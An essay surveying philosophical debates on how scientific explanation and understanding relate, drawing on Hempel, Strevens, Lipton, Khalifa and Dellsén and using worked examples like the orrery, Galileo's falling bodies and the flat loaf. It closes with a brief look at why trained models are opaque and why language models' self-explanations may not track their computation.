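# Explanation and understanding in philosophy of science and hermeneutics, and what they imply for explaining AI systems

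## What explaining and understanding are, and four ways one may depend on the other

To explain something is, roughly, to give the reason for it or describe how it came about. To understand it is to grasp that reason. People mostly ask for explanations because they want to understand, but philosophers disagree about how closely the two are connected. Some hold that nobody can understand an event without an explanation of it. Others think explanations are facts about the world that would exist even if no one understood anything. A long tradition in hermeneutics, the theory of interpreting texts, actions and other expressions of meaning, treats the two as opposed. It reserves *Verstehen*, the German word for understanding, for grasping what an action or a text means rather than what caused it. The same questions now arise about artificial intelligence, because engineers build systems whose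 behaviour they cannot readily explain, and some of those systems produce explanations themselves.

### Three things called an explanation

The verb "to explain" can take very different kinds of subject. Potochnik illustrates this in *Scientific Explanation* with a teaspoon of salt that will not dissolve in a beaker of water. A chemist can explain to her audience why no more salt will dissolve, a solubility graph can explain it, and so can the fact that the solution is saturated. The chemist performs an act, which needs an audience. The graph conveys content that a lecture or an equation could also convey. The saturation of the solution is a fact about the beaker, and it would account for the undissolved salt even if there were no chemists.

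Potochnik takes the distinction from Craver's *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation* (2014). Craver adds mental representations as a further subject of the verb "explain", while conceding that English speakers would normally call that understanding. Craver tests for the ambiguity by joining different kinds of subject in one sentence. "The chemist and the saturation point explain why the salt stayed put" sounds odd because only the chemist explains by communicating. The ambiguity is partly an accident of English. Craver notes that the German verb *erklären* contains the idea of making something clear, and so suggests a speaker or a text.

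Distinguishing the act of explaining from its content matters because either can fail while the other succeeds. Craver imagines a neuroscience teacher lecturing on the action potential, the electrical pulse by which nerve cells signal. If the teacher gives a flawless account but the students lack the background to follow it, the act of communication fails although the content is true. He might instead teach that black holes inside the cell produce the pulse. If the students follow him easily and repeat this in the exam, he has communicated successfully, but the content is false.

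Craver gives priority to the facts. He thinks a lecture or a model is a good explanation only if it correctly describes what in the world produces the phenomenon, and that it makes sense to say some phenomena have explanations even though they are too complex for anyone ever to understand. Potochnik agrees that an explanation has to depict what is responsible for the phenomenon, but denies that this is enough. She thinks an explanation must also give the facts to the people who seek it in a form they can use, and that philosophers have wrongly treated this as an afterthought.

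### Senses of understanding

"Understand" is at least as ambiguous. *No Understanding without Explanation* (Strevens 2013) begins with a cat on a mat. Someone who is fully aware of the cat, the mat and their relative position understands *that* the cat is on the mat, but may have no idea how it got there. Perhaps the cat likes the mat, or perhaps somebody drugged it and left it there to recover. Only a person who grasps the right story understands *why* the cat is on the mat. Most of the philosophical debate concerns this understanding-why. Strevens sees no interesting difference between understanding why the dinosaurs died out and understanding how they did.

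People also understand theories. Strevens calls this understanding *with* a theory, which means being able to use it to construct, or at least follow, explanations of a range of phenomena. The explanations only have to be ones that would be correct if the theory were true. Phlogiston theory, for example, is the discarded view that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. A historian of chemistry can understand the theory very well, although the chemists who believed it did not understand combustion.

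Strevens connects these senses through the idea of grasping. To understand why something happened is to grasp a correct explanation of it, and grasping an explanation takes more than knowing it. Suppose a student learns from a reliable source that Newton's laws entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion. She knows the propositions in the explanation and that the conclusion follows from them. If she cannot see how it follows, or has only a dim idea of what Newton's second law means, then on Strevens's view she does not understand why the planets obey Kepler's laws. He offers no theory of what grasping is and calls the question perhaps the deepest in philosophy. This is a large gap in his account, because grasping is all that distinguishes the student from someone who does understand.

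Some sentences about understanding contain no "why", such as "a mechanic understands engines" or "a historian understands the American Civil War". They describe what philosophers call objectual understanding, a grasp of a subject or system as a connected whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a mechanic who can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. She need not use a theory of engines to understand them, so her understanding differs from what Strevens calls "understanding with". Philosophers still dispute whether objectual understanding is more than a well-organised body of understanding-why.

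The feeling of having understood, or sense of understanding, is distinct from understanding itself. Conspiracy theories, for example, often give people this feeling. The psychologist Frank Keil has argued that people regularly believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they do not. Conversely, an anxious student may get every answer right, for the right reasons, and still feel lost. Carl Hempel, a central figure in the modern theory of explanation, gave understanding little place in his account, partly because he associated it with this feeling, which is not a test of a scientific account. Decades later, the philosopher of science Henk de Regt argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishing the two helped make understanding a respectable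 topic in the philosophy of science again.

### The deductive-nomological model and its causal rivals

Modern discussion of scientific explanation begins, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, with the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means "having to do with laws"). On this model an explanation is an argument. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, divide it into the explanandum, the sentence that describes the phenomenon to be explained, and the explanans, the sentences that account for it. (Later writers often use the same two words for the phenomenon and for the facts behind it.) The explanans contains statements of particular conditions, C₁ to Cₖ, and general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ. Together they entail the explanandum, E. A metal bar that begins to rust, an example the encyclopedia's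 entry on understanding credits to the philosopher Kevin McCain, fits the pattern like this:

> C₁: This bar is iron.
> C₂: This bar stood in moist air for a month.
> L₁: Any iron that stands in moist air for a month begins to rust.
> Therefore, E: This bar began to rust.

The law is cruder than a chemist would like, but the form is right. Hempel and Oppenheim impose four conditions on such an argument:

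- The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans.
- The explanans must contain at least one general law, and the derivation must actually need it. Without L₁, nothing follows about rust.
- Experiment or observation must be able to test the explanans, at least in principle.
- The sentences in the explanans must be true.

They considered requiring only that an explanation be strongly supported by evidence, not that it be true. They decided against this because a refuted account would then count as having been a correct explanation until contrary evidence was found, and it is more natural to say that it was never correct.

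The requirement of a law makes many everyday explanations incomplete. If someone says that a car overturned because a tyre blew out, they cite no law, and nobody could have predicted the accident from the blown tyre alone. Hempel and Oppenheim count this as a defect because they hold that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. C₁, C₂ and L₁ explain the rust once someone has seen it, and anyone who knew them beforehand could have predicted it. None of the four conditions concerns anyone's understanding, so the argument about the bar is just as good an explanation if nobody reads it.

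Hempel and Oppenheim called explanations of this type causal, but they meant only that, by law, conditions of one kind are always accompanied by an event of another kind. Later causal accounts require more than a derivation from laws, because a derivation can include something that made no difference. For example, no man who takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant, and Mr Jones takes them, so it follows that he does not become pregnant. The premises may all be true, but the pills have nothing to do with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes several ways to fix this problem. Mechanists explain the rust by describing the parts involved and what they do to one another: iron atoms lose electrons, oxygen takes them up in a film of water, and iron oxide forms. Strevens, in his own causal theory, starts from all the physical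 influences on the bar and removes whatever the rusting did not depend on, such as the bar's exact shape. On James Woodward's interventionist account, an explanation must answer questions about what would have happened if something had been changed, such as whether the bar would have rusted in dry air or under a coat of paint. The pills fail this test because taking Mr Jones off them would change nothing. The accounts also differ in what a person understands when she understands the rust. On Hempel's account she sees how certain sentences bear on one another, whereas on a causal account she sees how the rust depends on the water and the air.

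### Four dependences

Once the senses are apart, the vague idea that explanation and understanding belong together breaks up into four claims:

1. Understanding requires an explanation.
2. Having an explanation is enough for understanding.
3. Something counts as an explanation only if it can produce understanding.
4. Whoever explains must understand, and being able to explain shows that one does.

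Each of the four views has defenders and critics. Strevens holds that understanding why something is so requires a correct explanation, but understanding that it is so does not. Khalifa comes close to saying that having an explanation is enough for understanding, because he takes understanding to be knowledge of a correct explanation. The student who knows that Newton's laws entail Kepler's is meant as a counterexample. Potochnik says that explanations must be able to create human understanding. Craver has to deny this because he thinks there are phenomena that nobody will ever understand.

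There is less explicit argument about the fourth claim, which concerns the explainer. Craver assumes that people who explain something understand it. Strevens treats the ability to construct an explanation as strong evidence of understanding but does not require it, because he thinks many people understand the tides without being able to construct an explanation of them from gravitational physics. The epistemologist Linda Zagzebski finds it implausible that someone could understand the Civil War and be unable to explain it. Her point is about whether people who understand something can explain it, so one could accept it and still doubt the fourth claim, that everyone who explains something understands it.

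The example of a flat loaf of bread shows that the four claims are logically separate, meaning that any one of them could be false while the other three were true. The baker mixed the dough with water so hot that it killed the yeast, and dough without live yeast makes no gas to lift it. In this example, that sentence is the explanation, and "having" it means knowing that it is true.

Suppose the baker has never heard or framed any such account, and has learned from years of handling dough what hot, tepid and cold water will each do to a loaf. If she understands why this one is flat, then understanding does not require an explanation, but her case doesn't show what explanations do for people who have them. Her son has read the sentence in a trustworthy book and knows it is true, but he has no idea what yeast is or how heat could affect it. If he does not understand, then having an explanation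 is not enough. The sentence can still help other readers understand, and his case doesn't count against the claim about explainers either, since he has not tried to explain the loaf to anyone.

Suppose a complete and accurate record existed of every molecule in the dough, far too long for any human to take in. If that record is an explanation of the flat loaf, an explanation need not be able to produce understanding. But nobody has the record, so it is no evidence that people can have an explanation and fail to understand. Finally, a guest reads the sentence aloud from a foreign cookbook, in a language he can pronounce but doesn't speak. The baker's sister, who speaks it, sees at once what went wrong. If the guest has explained the loaf to her, he has done so without understanding it or knowing the explanation himself. A philosopher could dispute any of these descriptions. She might say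 that the baker has an explanation she cannot put into words, or that reading aloud is not explaining. Settling one of these disputes would not settle the others.

### Trained models and requests for explanation

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A training procedure sets these by running the model on many examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to shrink the error. A bank might train a model on past loans and then use it to score new applicants. An applicant who is refused because of her score will want to know why, if only to learn what she could change. The bank also has reason to ask, since the model may have picked up an accidental pattern in the old records that doesn't help predict who repays. The bank's engineers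 can look up every parameter and deduce the score from her application and the parameters, much as Hempel and Oppenheim require, with the rule of calculation in place of a law. But the deduction may take millions or billions of steps of arithmetic, and a person who checked them all would still not be able to tell the applicant anything useful. People call such a model opaque, and researchers have developed separate methods for producing shorter accounts of what it does. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to continue a passage, add another complication. When a user asks one why it gave a certain answer, it will usually produce a fluent paragraph that reads like an explanation, whether or not it matches the computation that led to the answer.

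## Whether one can understand without an explanation

A baker who knows from experience what hot water will do to a loaf seems to understand something she could not explain. Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, argued in *Understanding without Explanation* (2009) that such people exist, and much of the later debate responds to him. Few would deny that someone can understand how to sew without having an explanation of anything, so Lipton set skills aside and focused on the harder case of understanding-why.

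Lipton's argument depends on separating an explanation from what it does for the people who have it. In *What Good Is an Explanation?*, he calls the intrinsic good that explanations provide "understanding". In the 2009 paper he divides this good into four kinds of knowledge: of what causes a phenomenon, of its necessity, of what was possible, and of how it fits with other phenomena. If understanding consists of such knowledge, a person might gain it without an explanation. Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, compares explanation on this view to burning lumber, which is one way to get heat but not the only one.

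### Lipton's four cases

Lipton gives at least one case for each kind of knowledge, and for causes he uses the motion of the planets. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every two years it appears to move west for a couple of months. This happens because Earth, on its shorter and faster orbit, overtakes Mars, which then appears to slip backwards like a slow car seen from a faster one. A person can watch this happen in an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Lipton thinks she may then understand the backward motion even if she cannot put what she has learned into words and can only show people the orrery. He makes the same claim about a scientist who has become expert with a complicated machine. Lipton holds that an explanation must represent its information explicitly, so he counts these as cases of tacit understanding without an explanation.

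Lipton's example for necessity is Galileo's argument about falling bodies. Suppose that heavier bodies fall faster and that a light body is tied to a heavy one. The light body should slow the heavy one, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy body alone. But the pair is also a single body, heavier than either part, so it should fall faster. It cannot do both, so the acceleration of a falling body cannot depend on its mass. Lipton thinks that anyone who follows this argument understands why acceleration must be independent of mass. He does not count it as an explanation, because it only derives a contradiction from the opposite assumption and does not directly show why bodies fall with the same acceleration.

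Lipton's example for possibility is a rigged boxing match. Baker is much the better boxer but has agreed to take a dive against Able in the tenth round. In the fifth, Able knocks him out with a lucky uppercut. The agreement did not cause the knockout, but Lipton thinks that knowing about the agreement still helps someone understand why Able won, since Able would have won without the punch.

Lipton draws the last of the four, unification, from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. He observed that physicists learn from shared worked problems, which he called exemplars, such as the inclined plane and the conical pendulum. They come to see a new problem as similar to one they can already solve, often without any rule that states the similarity. On Lipton's reading, these physicists know by analogy, without an explanation, how different phenomena belong together.

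### Whether an explanation must be statable

Strevens denies that one can understand without an explanation. On his account, which he calls the simple view, understanding why something is so just is grasping a correct explanation of it. He treats the explanation as a set of propositions with a certain structure, so a person who grasps it has to grasp both that the propositions hold and how they fit together. (An idealised model can still be correct in his sense, provided that what it implies about which factors make a difference is true.) A person can grasp the propositions without being able to state them. So Strevens says of the orrery that the viewer grasps a correct explanation which she cannot articulate, though someone else could.

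Lipton and Strevens could agree about everything that happens in the viewer's mind and still disagree about whether to call it an explanation. Khalifa illustrates this with three people and a switch. Dan knows that flipping the switch starts and stops an oscillator, but he has no words for either. Emily knows the same and can say it in English. Fred is mute and says it in sign language. Fred has obviously given an explanation. But if Dan flips the switch to show somebody what it does, and his gestures are clear enough, it is hard to see why his improvised signs should count for less than Fred's.

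Höhl's *Scientific Understanding* (2024) defends at length the view that scientific understanding and explanation cannot be separated. Höhl defines explanation broadly, as a representation of relations in a phenomenon that gives reasons for its features, so an image or an orrery can itself be an explanation. But she says that a viewer who cannot produce any explanation from the model has not understood. She also quotes the philosopher Victor Gijsbers, whose objection to Lipton is similar but more lenient toward people who lack the words. Gijsbers says that merely seeing the planets go backwards is not enough, since the night sky shows that too. The viewer has to notice what produces the effect, in particular that Earth takes less time to go round the sun. Once she has grasped this, he thinks, she has an explanation, and it would be pedantic to deny it because she lacks the vocabulary.

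To show why articulation matters, Höhl describes two scientists, Amy and Bob, who run identical laser systems equally well. Bob knows from trying many positions that the mirrors work best in a certain one. Amy can also explain that in this position the light beams are in phase and reinforce one another. Amy plainly understands the laser better. But Bob lacks the information about phases, not just the words for it, so the comparison doesn't show that articulation matters. A fairer comparison would be between Amy and someone who reliably sensed how the beams combine but could not describe it.

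Höhl's other reason is that if a person can make none of her understanding explicit, neither she nor anybody else can check whether she has understood or has only been lucky. This is a serious worry in science, where other people need to be able to examine a claim. But it is about detecting understanding, which can be done without a verbal account. Someone could ask the orrery viewer to set the planets so that Mars is about to turn back, or to show what would happen if Earth went round more slowly than Mars. A lucky guesser would soon go wrong. Höhl accepts that tacit understanding exists but denies that it is what scientists mean when they name understanding as an aim of science.

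It therefore seems too much to require that people be able to state an explanation of whatever they understand. But without that requirement, the claim that understanding needs an explanation is weaker than it appeared. If any correct mental representation of causes counts as an explanation, nobody could know the causes of something without having an explanation of it, and an orrery could never have been a counterexample.

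### The boxers and the falling bodies

The people in the cases of Galileo and the boxers can put everything they know into words, but they may not know the right thing. Strevens thinks that a spectator who knows only that the match is fixed may believe she understands why Able won, but she doesn't, because she grasps the wrong explanation. He mentions that other philosophers would allow a correct explanation to include a backup cause such as the fix, though he doesn't quite agree with them. Khalifa thinks the spectator has some understanding, but less than someone who also knows about the uppercut.

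The disagreement shrinks if we specify what she understands, because she understands only what she can explain. She can explain why Able was going to win one way or another, because she knows that Baker had agreed to lose. She cannot explain why the fight ended as it did, and it seems natural to say that she does not understand that either.

Wilkenfeld (2023), in *Understanding Necessarily and Understanding Actually*, acknowledges a general worry of this kind about Lipton, that understanding why something must be so has a different object from understanding the actual phenomenon. He defends Lipton by arguing that, on at least some recent accounts of understanding, a person who knows why something had to happen can use that knowledge to understand the actual phenomenon. But Wilkenfeld is mainly concerned with absolute necessity, where no contingent fact is responsible for the outcome. Baker's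 corrupt agreement is a contingent fact, so the defence is more promising for Galileo than for the boxers.

Galileo's argument is also the hardest case for Lipton's critics. Strevens says that it relies on a physical intuition, that a rope is not the sort of thing that affects how bodies fall. He says the listener has implicitly grasped part of the correct physical explanation if that intuition belongs to it, and otherwise has only the impression of understanding. The full explanation, he says, depends on the equivalence of gravitational and inertial mass, which means that gravity pulls harder on a heavier body but the body resists acceleration in the same proportion. Höhl finds an explanation in the argument itself, namely that acceleration is independent of mass because the alternative is logically impossible. She thinks Lipton overlooks this only because he expects explanations to cite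 causes. Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, agrees with Lipton. He thinks that demanding an explanation from someone who has followed the thought experiment makes understanding more highbrow than it is.

Höhl is right that not all explanations are causal, but her reply counts too many arguments as explanations. Reasons to believe that something is so are not always reasons why it is so. Khalifa gives an example using parity, a mirror symmetry in particle physics: either strong interactions conserve parity or unicorns exist; unicorns do not exist; therefore strong interactions conserve parity. The argument is sound but doesn't explain why they conserve it. Galileo's argument is much more illuminating because it shows what is wrong with the rival idea. But someone who knows only that argument still can't say what makes bodies fall alike. In Strevens's terms, this person seems to understand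 that acceleration must be independent of mass, but not yet why.

### Explanation as the ideal

Khalifa doesn't dispute the four verdicts. He grants that people can understand without an explanation and asks why explanation still seems so important. He finds the answer in a premise that he calls Lipton's Assumption, which comes from Lipton's argument. According to this assumption, if someone understands a phenomenon by knowing some fact, a correct explanation of the phenomenon would also give her knowledge of that fact.

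In the orrery case, p is the backward motion of Mars, b is the fact that Earth's overtaking causes it, and e is the account in an astronomy textbook. The Assumption makes explanation the standard for deciding which knowledge counts as understanding. Someone who knows a correct explanation has some understanding by definition, whereas pictures, analogies and deductions provide it only sometimes. "Four is to number as D is to letter" is a good analogy, but it doesn't help anyone understand why four is a number. Khalifa concludes that explanation is the ideal of understanding, roughly as a morally ideal person sets a standard that others meet to varying degrees.

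He then goes further than Lipton, arguing that whenever someone understands a phenomenon without an explanation, some correct and reasonably good explanation would give her all of that understanding and more. He calls this the Superior Explanation Thesis and defends it case by case. Galileo's argument rules out mass as the explanation of how bodies accelerate, but someone who knows what the acceleration does depend on can rule out mass too, and she also has the correct explanation. In Kuhn's case, if the physicists' sense of similarity already contains a general pattern of reasoning that covers both the old problem and the new one, they have an explanation. If it doesn't, an explanation would supply the missing pattern.

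These arguments are not equally good. Emily is supposed to understand the oscillator better than Dan because she also knows that a certain English sentence describes what the switch does, but it is hard to see how this knowledge about English improves her understanding of the oscillator. Kelp raises a different difficulty, using the example of a student who has read and memorised that gravitational acceleration depends on the net forces on an object rather than on its mass. Khalifa says of rote learners in general that they have some understanding and could have more. That may be true, but the Superior Explanation Thesis seems to imply that this student already understands more than someone who has worked through Galileo's argument, which few teachers would accept.

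Even if the thesis is true, it does not make explanation necessary for understanding. The thesis is that a better explanation exists, and the person may not have it. Khalifa himself says that Lipton has given compelling evidence against necessity, and he defends explanation as the better route to understanding.

Lipton's Assumption still makes understanding depend on explanation in a weaker way. As Khalifa spells it out, whenever some piece of knowledge amounts to understanding a phenomenon, a correct explanation of that phenomenon exists. The people in Lipton's examples lack explanations, but there are explanations of the backward motion, the falling bodies and Able's victory. If something had no explanation, nobody could understand why it was so, even on Lipton's account. Strevens accepts the same consequence for fundamental laws. If general relativity is fundamental, no one understands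 why mass interacts with space-time as it does, however well physicists can use the theory to explain other things.

### Understanding what has no explanation

Dellsén, in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that facts without explanations still leave something to understand. He agrees with Strevens that understanding-why always comes with an explanation. His subject is objectual understanding, the grasp of a phenomenon as a connected whole, and he defines it through dependence:

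> A person understands a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what the phenomenon or its relevant parts depend on and what depends on them.

(This paraphrases his definition slightly.) A model here is any structure that someone interprets as representing a thing, such as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Causation is the most familiar kind of dependence, but there are others. For example, Xanthippe's widowhood depends on Socrates' death, but his death didn't cause it in the ordinary way. The greater the model's accuracy and comprehensiveness, taken together, the more the person understands, and the context determines how much is enough for us to say without qualification that they understand.

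A good model of this kind also records where there is no dependence, though this information often doesn't help explain the thing in question. The sun and the moon look almost the same size from Earth because the sun is about 400 times wider and happens to be about 400 times further away. Astronomers long suspected a connection between the two apparent sizes. Dellsén holds that someone who learns they are independent understands them better, because she can leave out of her model an arrow she might have drawn. On his account, Galileo's argument likewise improves our understanding of gravitational acceleration a little. We learn from it that the acceleration doesn't depend on mass, but not what it does depend on.

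Brute facts, which have no explanation, are the extreme case. A possible example is the value of the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that describes the strength of electromagnetic forces. No accepted theory explains this value, and it may have no explanation. If so, Dellsén says, a physicist who discovered this would understand electromagnetism better than one still looking for an explanation.

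An older example from the epistemologist Jonathan Kvanvig concerns an electron that has an equal chance of going left or right. It goes left. Kvanvig thinks that nothing explains this, though a physicist could understand the system perfectly well. Höhl reports Khalifa's reply and sides with him: quantum theory lets physicists derive the chances, and such a derivation is itself an explanation, even if it is not a causal one. Khalifa extends this to the question of why the electron went left rather than right, using a criterion from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. Let E be the outcome "left", F the outcome "right" and B the background conditions. A factor A is relevant to why E happened rather than F if

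> P(E | A & B & (E or F)) ≠ P(E | B & (E or F)),

that is, if learning A changes the probability of E, given that one of the two outcomes occurred.

Dellsén answers by varying the example. Suppose the electron could have gone through either of two chance processes, each of which sends it left half the time. Learning which process it went through leaves the probability of "left" at one half, so by Hitchcock's criterion the process is irrelevant to why the electron went left rather than right. Yet anyone who learns which process it was surely understands the event better. Someone who thinks understanding requires explanation could reply that the process explains how the electron got where it did, even if it doesn't explain why it went left rather than right. That reply would not help with a fact that has no explanation at all, and Dellsén's argument requires only that such a fact be possible.

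Another of Dellsén's examples is less convincing. In 1913 the physicist Niels Bohr proposed that the electrons in an atom can occupy only certain orbits, and used this to explain why hydrogen emits light only at particular wavelengths. Dellsén says that Bohr improved our understanding of the atom but explained only the light, since he assumed the orbits without explaining them. But how an atom emits light seems to be a feature of the atom. If it is, Bohr explained part of what there is to understand about atoms, and the example fits the rival view just as well.

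Dellsén argues against a principle with two parts. The first is that a person understands a phenomenon only if she grasps enough of an explanation of it or its features. The second is that, other things being equal, she understands it better the more of the explanation she grasps. His best cases are evidence against the second part. The physicist who learns that the fine-structure constant is a brute fact, one with no explanation, understands more than before without grasping any more of an explanation, but she could already explain a great deal about electromagnetism. The cases don't clearly show that somebody could understand electromagnetism, or an engine, while having no explanation of anything about it. Any model comprehensive enough to give someone an understanding of an engine would include what makes the wheels turn and what happens when the fuel runs out. Dellsén himself says that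 a good enough model contains the information needed to explain whatever about the phenomenon has an explanation.

Understanding-why, then, depends on explanation only modestly. A correct explanation must exist, and the person must have grasped at least part of it, though she need not be able to put it into words. Someone who shares Kelp's view of Galileo's argument will reject the grasping requirement, but even on Lipton's own premise, there must be an explanation to grasp. Objectual understanding depends on explanation more loosely. People can deepen it by learning that one thing has nothing to do with another, or that a fact has no explanation, so how much they can explain doesn't fully measure how much they understand. They could understand a system without any explanations only if nothing in it depended on anything else.

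## Whether an explanation brings understanding, and whether it must

Even if people can understand why something is so only when a correct explanation of it exists, having that explanation may not make them understand. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) point out that understanding always involves someone who understands, whereas we can properly say that a theory explains a phenomenon. A person can therefore have a complete explanation and still not understand.

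### Knowing the explanation

The student in Strevens's example knows from a reliable source that Newton's laws entail Kepler's, but does not see how. One of Kepler's laws relates the length of a planet's year, T, to its distance from the sun, r. For a circular orbit, Newton's theory yields this law in two steps. The pull of the sun, whose mass is M, has to equal the force that keeps a planet of mass m on its circle (G is a constant of nature):

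> GMm/r² = m × 4π²r/T²

The planet's mass appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

> T² = (4π²/GM) × r³

Kepler said that the square of a planet's year grows with the cube of its distance from the sun. Anyone who follows the derivation of this law can see why a planet's own mass doesn't affect the length of its year, and that the years would be shorter if the sun were heavier, whereas the student knows only that a derivation exists.

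Strevens compares a student who has little idea what Newton's second law means to people who know facts about elms but cannot tell elms from beeches. The student could not understand anything the law explains, even if someone walked her through the algebra.

The problem also arises when an explanation involves no derivation. Suppose a strip of blue litmus paper turns red when dipped in lemon juice, and a chemist tells a bystander that it turned red because the juice is acidic. The bystander now knows the answer to the question of why it turned red, but if he has no idea what acids do to the dye, it seems wrong to say that he understands why. In *Against understanding (as a condition on explanation)*, Skow (2018) holds that, in general, knowing the answer to a why-question is not sufficient for understanding why.

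Newman (2014), in *EMU and inference*, imagines giving his four-year-old daughter a simple explanation of why planes fly. He tells her that the curved top of the wing makes the air move faster above it than below, so the pressure from below is greater and the plane stays up. She knows what the words mean, believes her father and can repeat what he said. But when he asks how a hang-glider stays up, she stares at him blankly. Newman concludes that she knows the explanation but does not understand it.

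One reply is that these people do understand, but only a little. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld says this of his six-year-old, who knows that he came home late because a meeting ran long. She understands his lateness to some degree, but his wife understands it better, because she has sat through such meetings and can work out what might have prolonged this one and how he felt about it.

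The reply is convincing in the case of Wilkenfeld's daughter, who can presumably work out that he would have been home on time if the meeting had ended on time. The bystander can likewise guess that the paper would have stayed blue in plain water. The reply is less convincing in the case of Newman's daughter, who can only repeat her sentences. If she understands nothing while the others understand a little, the difference does not come from knowing the explanation, since they all know it.

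Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, builds the idea of degrees into a formal logic. Each explanation in the logic has a grade, and higher grades allow an explanation to support more demanding claims to understand. In words, the central definition is:

> Person i understands why φ at level n if and only if there is a single explanation t, of grade n or higher, such that in every situation compatible with what i knows, φ is true and t is available to i as an explanation of φ.

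The word "single" matters when someone is unsure of the cause. A person who cannot tell whether lightning or arson started a forest fire can combine the two into the explanation "one or the other", but the logic gives the combination a lower grade because it is less specific. Wei identifies level 1 with knowing why and level 2 with ordinary understanding. An earlier version of the logic separates them without grades. Writing t : φ for "t explains φ" and Kᵢ for "i knows that", it has roughly:

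> Knowing why: ∃t Kᵢ(t : φ)
> Understanding why: ∃t₁∃t₂ Kᵢ(t₂ : (t₁ : φ))

On this version, to understand why the litmus paper turned red, the bystander needs to know the acidity of the juice (t₁) and some chemistry that explains why acidity turns the paper red (t₂). This seems a reasonable requirement, but he could learn the chemistry by heart too, and would then satisfy the formula while understanding no more than Newman's daughter. The graded logic leaves the same question open. It can represent one person as understanding better than another, but it does not specify what the better understanding consists in, because Wei does not decide which features of an explanation make a standard of understanding more demanding.

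### What to add to knowledge

Strevens says the student lacks "grasping", a term he declined for years to explain. Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, observed that philosophers often speak of "seeing" or "grasping" how things fit together, usually without explaining what they mean. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, proposes that a person grasps a property, roughly, to the extent that she can recognise instances of it. This fits the person who cannot tell an elm from a beech, and the student who knows Newton's law but could not pick out the forces acting on a planet. It applies less obviously to a student who knows what the laws mean but cannot follow the derivation, though perhaps following a derivation means recognising each step as an instance of valid reasoning.

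Other philosophers say the missing element is the ability to use the explanation. Wilkenfeld summarises the epistemologist Alison Hills as holding that a person who understands can follow an explanation, construct one and modify it. Such a person can therefore draw conclusions that nobody has given them, which Newman's daughter could not do for the hang-glider.

De Regt thinks that scientists understand a phenomenon only if they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, which means roughly one that they can use. He describes a student who has memorised Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, and knows all the relevant conditions, but cannot use any of this to explain how a jet flies. A theory is intelligible to scientists, on his test, if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. A physicist meets this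 test for Newton's theory if she can tell at once that a heavier sun would mean shorter years. Solving equations correctly by rote would not be enough, and neither would feeling at home with the theory. A theory that is intelligible to one scientist may not be to another.

Wilkenfeld thinks that such abilities come from compressing the information. He remembers a fellow graduate student who prepared for an exam by memorising an entire proof about a system of logic. If the student had forgotten even one trivial step in the middle, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers only the general strategy and the rules of the system, and reconstructs the rest when she needs it. On Wilkenfeld's account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. The graduate student's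 case goes further than that of the Kepler student, who had never seen the derivation, because he could have written out every line of his proof.

Khalifa doubts that any of this requires a special theory of understanding. He had earlier suggested that someone understands why a thing is so if she knows that the explanans is true, that the explanandum is true, and that a certain link between them is correct. When de Regt cited the student of Bernoulli as a counterexample, Khalifa answered that the student lacked only ordinary skill in deduction. Newman thinks the missing skill is more than deduction. The undergraduates in his philosophy of science course have forgotten most of their physics, but when they hear the account of the wing, they see that a hang-glider works in the same way. They have to pick out which properties of the wing matter and notice them in a new object, and rules of deduction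 are not enough for that. Newman concludes that understanding involves knowing how to do something as well as knowing that certain things are true.

Khalifa, in *EMU Defended*, replies that the undergraduates simply know more. They know that a difference in pressure explains how a hang-glider flies as well as how a plane does, and they may know in more detail how the pressure and the flight are connected. This reply is weak on its own, because Newman could also teach his daughter a sentence about hang-gliders and another about the details, and she would still have nothing to say about the next object he mentioned.

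But Khalifa also accepts that knowledge itself requires abilities such as perception, memory and inference. Scientists who know a correct explanation must also be able to tell it from incorrect ones, for instance by designing an experiment. He thinks understanding requires no abilities beyond these. However, the Kepler student also used a reliable ability when she picked a source she could trust, and most philosophers would say this is enough for her to know the explanation she got from it. Khalifa can answer that she therefore understands to some degree, and that a physicist who can test the explanation understands more.

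Khalifa, Newman and de Regt therefore disagree less than they seem to. They can all agree that a person who can only repeat an explanation is in a poor position, and that being able to work with what she knows would improve it. They disagree about whether to count this ability as more knowledge of the explanation or as something added to it. Hills offers a case against calling it knowledge. A student learns from a good book why Napoleon was a great general. Her teacher, who is usually right, then tells her that he was not, and she ignores him. Hills thinks the student no longer knows why Napoleon was great, because she has disregarded good evidence, but still understands why he was. Whether or not Hills is right, having an explanation is enough for understanding only if "having" it includes being able to use it.

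### Whether an explanation must produce understanding

Hempel and Oppenheim rejected the requirement that an explanation be the sort of thing that produces understanding, even though an explanation could meet it and still leave some people none the wiser. In *Explanation classification depends on understanding*, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2018) present Hempel and Oppenheim's argument as a dilemma. If understanding is subjective, it is a feeling of familiarity, and scientists should not judge explanations by how they feel. If it is objective, it is just what someone has when she knows a deductive-nomological explanation, so requiring explanations to produce it adds nothing to the model. Hempel accepted that explanations bring understanding, which he says, in a passage Newman quotes, lies in the insight that the explanandum fits into a system of uniformities. But he regarded this understanding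 as a by-product of an explanation that is already good on other grounds.

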